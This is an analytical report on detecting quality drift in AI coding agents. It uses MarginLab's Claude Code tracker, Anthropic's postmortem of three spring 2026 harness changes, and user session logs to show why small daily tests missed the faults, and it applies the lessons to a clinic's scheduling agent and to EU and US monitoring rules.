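At 50 runs a day, collecting the 6,500 baseline runs needed to keep the result just significant would take 130 days. Repeating the same tasks every day helps somewhat. If differences in task difficulty account for 32% of the variance, as in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the p-value with 655 baseline runs falls from 0.14 to 0.08. Accounting for day effects would raise it again, as would accounting for the tracker's daily checks of three periods, which create many chances for a false alarm.

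The alert was therefore weak evidence of a decline. With a baseline of 655 runs, the 95% interval extends from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1, so the alert was not evidence that the agent had stayed the same either.

### Could a two-day fault explain a month's decline?

A member of the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a change on 26 January had introduced a fault in the harness and that Anthropic had withdrawn the change on 28 January. The fault was present for at most three of the daily tests, or 150 runs, whereas a fall of 4 points over 655 runs means about 26 extra failures. Many readers nevertheless took the reply as confirmation of the alert.

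The fault could have produced all 26 failures only if it lowered the success rate in those 150 runs by about 17 points, to 41%. If it affected only two of the tests, the rate in those two would have had to fall by 26 points, to 32%. Either drop would have exceeded the 14-point threshold for a single day. One commenter mentioned a rate of 50%, apparently for the latest day. Three days at that rate would add 12 failures and lower the monthly rate by 1.8 points, less than half of the reported fall.

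The harness fault was real, but it probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Some of the rest may have been chance. MarginLab could check this by leaving out the results from 26 to 28 January and comparing the remaining days with the baseline. If the rate is still well below 58%, either something else changed or the baseline was too high.

A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five rounds, or 1,500 runs, would reduce the daily standard error from 7.0 to 1.3 points but would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day at API prices. That figure is based on the tracker developer's estimate, in another Hacker News discussion, of $100 to $150 for 50 tasks. The developer was using a $200-a-month subscription instead and acknowledged that the daily results were not very useful.

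### Three harness changes in spring 2026

A second wave of complaints began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced them to three changes in its products.

| Change | Period | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Tests showed only a slight loss of quality |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
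| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 – 20 April | The original tests showed no loss |

All three changes were to the harness's settings, memory handling and prompts, not to the environment. The model's weights and the service that other developers use through the API stayed the same.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests and its employees' use of Claude Code didn't reproduce the problems.

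The second fault shows why. Anthropic meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after a long break, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. Finding the cause took more than a week, because an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers made the fault harder to reproduce and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* adds that employees had been using different versions of the program from the public.

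For several weeks, Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less and found no drop in performance. During the investigation, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error, and the worst result from many tests tends to overstate the real effect. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

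### Why the tracker stayed quiet

On 6 April, while the first two changes were still active, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that MarginLab's tracker showed a normal status. By then, many users were convinced that Claude Code had become much worse. A tracker with 50 tasks a day could easily have missed all three changes, for different reasons.

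The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, or about 1,700 runs. Even with a perfectly known baseline, a test on that many runs would detect a 3-point fall only about 70% of the time, and a 1-point fall 13% of the time. Anthropic describes the loss in its own tests as slight, so the actual fall may have been closer to 1 point.

The instruction to write less was active for only four days. With 200 runs, the tracker would have had about a 14% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. More runs per day would have solved this problem but cost more.

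More runs would not have helped the tracker detect the deleted reasoning, because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An automated test works on its task from start to finish without stopping, so its sessions are never idle that long.

### What users' own logs could show

Claude Code stores a record of every session on the user's computer, so researchers can study trajectories as well as success rates. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) analysed 6,852 of these records with Claude's help. The agent read 6.6 files per edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

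An agent that edits code without reading it first is likely to make mistakes, so a path measure like this might reveal a problem before the success rate does. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) argues that agents often recover from small errors, which keeps benchmark scores steady while users see the work get worse.

The timing, however, doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, that month, and *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that on 9 February the company began letting the model decide how long to reason. Either could have changed how the agent worked.

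The user's work changed as well. The published percentages imply about 83 edits a day in the first period and more than 600 a day from 13 February to 7 March. In early March, the user went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. Different projects can need different amounts of reading, so the raw ratio mixes changes in the agent with changes in its tasks. Comparing the same kind of task in the same project would partly separate the two.

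benvanik blamed a setting that hid the model's reasoning, because complaints grew as more sessions received it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting affected only the display and left the reasoning itself unchanged. If so, the two merely happened at the same time. The logs give good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but they can't identify the cause without a control.

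### What harness faults imply for environment changes

An unannounced change in a tool can go unnoticed for the same reasons as these faults, and it is usually harder to trace. Anthropic had a list of its own changes and could undo each one, but the clinic's operator has no such list for the scheduling API and may have only saved responses to compare.

A fault that affects only some requests is easy to miss in an average. Suppose an API update lowers the success rate from 80% to 50% on rescheduling requests, which are a tenth of the total. The overall rate falls by only 3 points, and a test on all requests needs about 2,900 runs on each side of the update to detect that. Among rescheduling requests the rate falls by 30 points, so about 36 of them on each side are enough. Collecting that many takes about 360 runs of all kinds on each side. This works only if the operator defined the groups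 before looking at the results.

The fixed test set needs unusual conditions as well as unusual requests. If the scheduling API starts logging users out after 30 minutes, a two-minute test won't reveal it, so the set needs a few tasks in which a simulated patient leaves for an hour and then comes back. Support tickets are a good source of such conditions, since Anthropic credits user reports with helping it find all three faults.

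The tests should run on the same systems that patients use. Anthropic's employees missed faults partly because they were using a different version of Claude Code. A software supplier may offer a separate test server that gets updates earlier or later than the real one, or has less data. The clinic can test the real server with dummy patients and appointment slots reserved for testing, so that no one loses a slot.

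An operator who relies on another company's harness also has to allow for updates to it. Anthropic now plans to release risky changes gradually and to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. This should mean fewer harness faults reach users, but it doesn't address changes in the tools those users have connected.

### Monitoring rules in late 2026

In the European Union, some operators will be legally required to keep records of this kind. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Systems that evaluate job applicants are in the high-risk group, while general programming agents usually are not. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the start of the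 obligations for this group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but the requirements it is meant to check are among those delayed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 72 also doesn't specify a sample size or a test for telling drift from chance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration recommended in draft guidance of January 2025 that makers of AI-enabled medical devices plan how to monitor performance after release. US law doesn't count appointment-scheduling software as a medical device, so the guidance wouldn't cover an agent like the clinic's.
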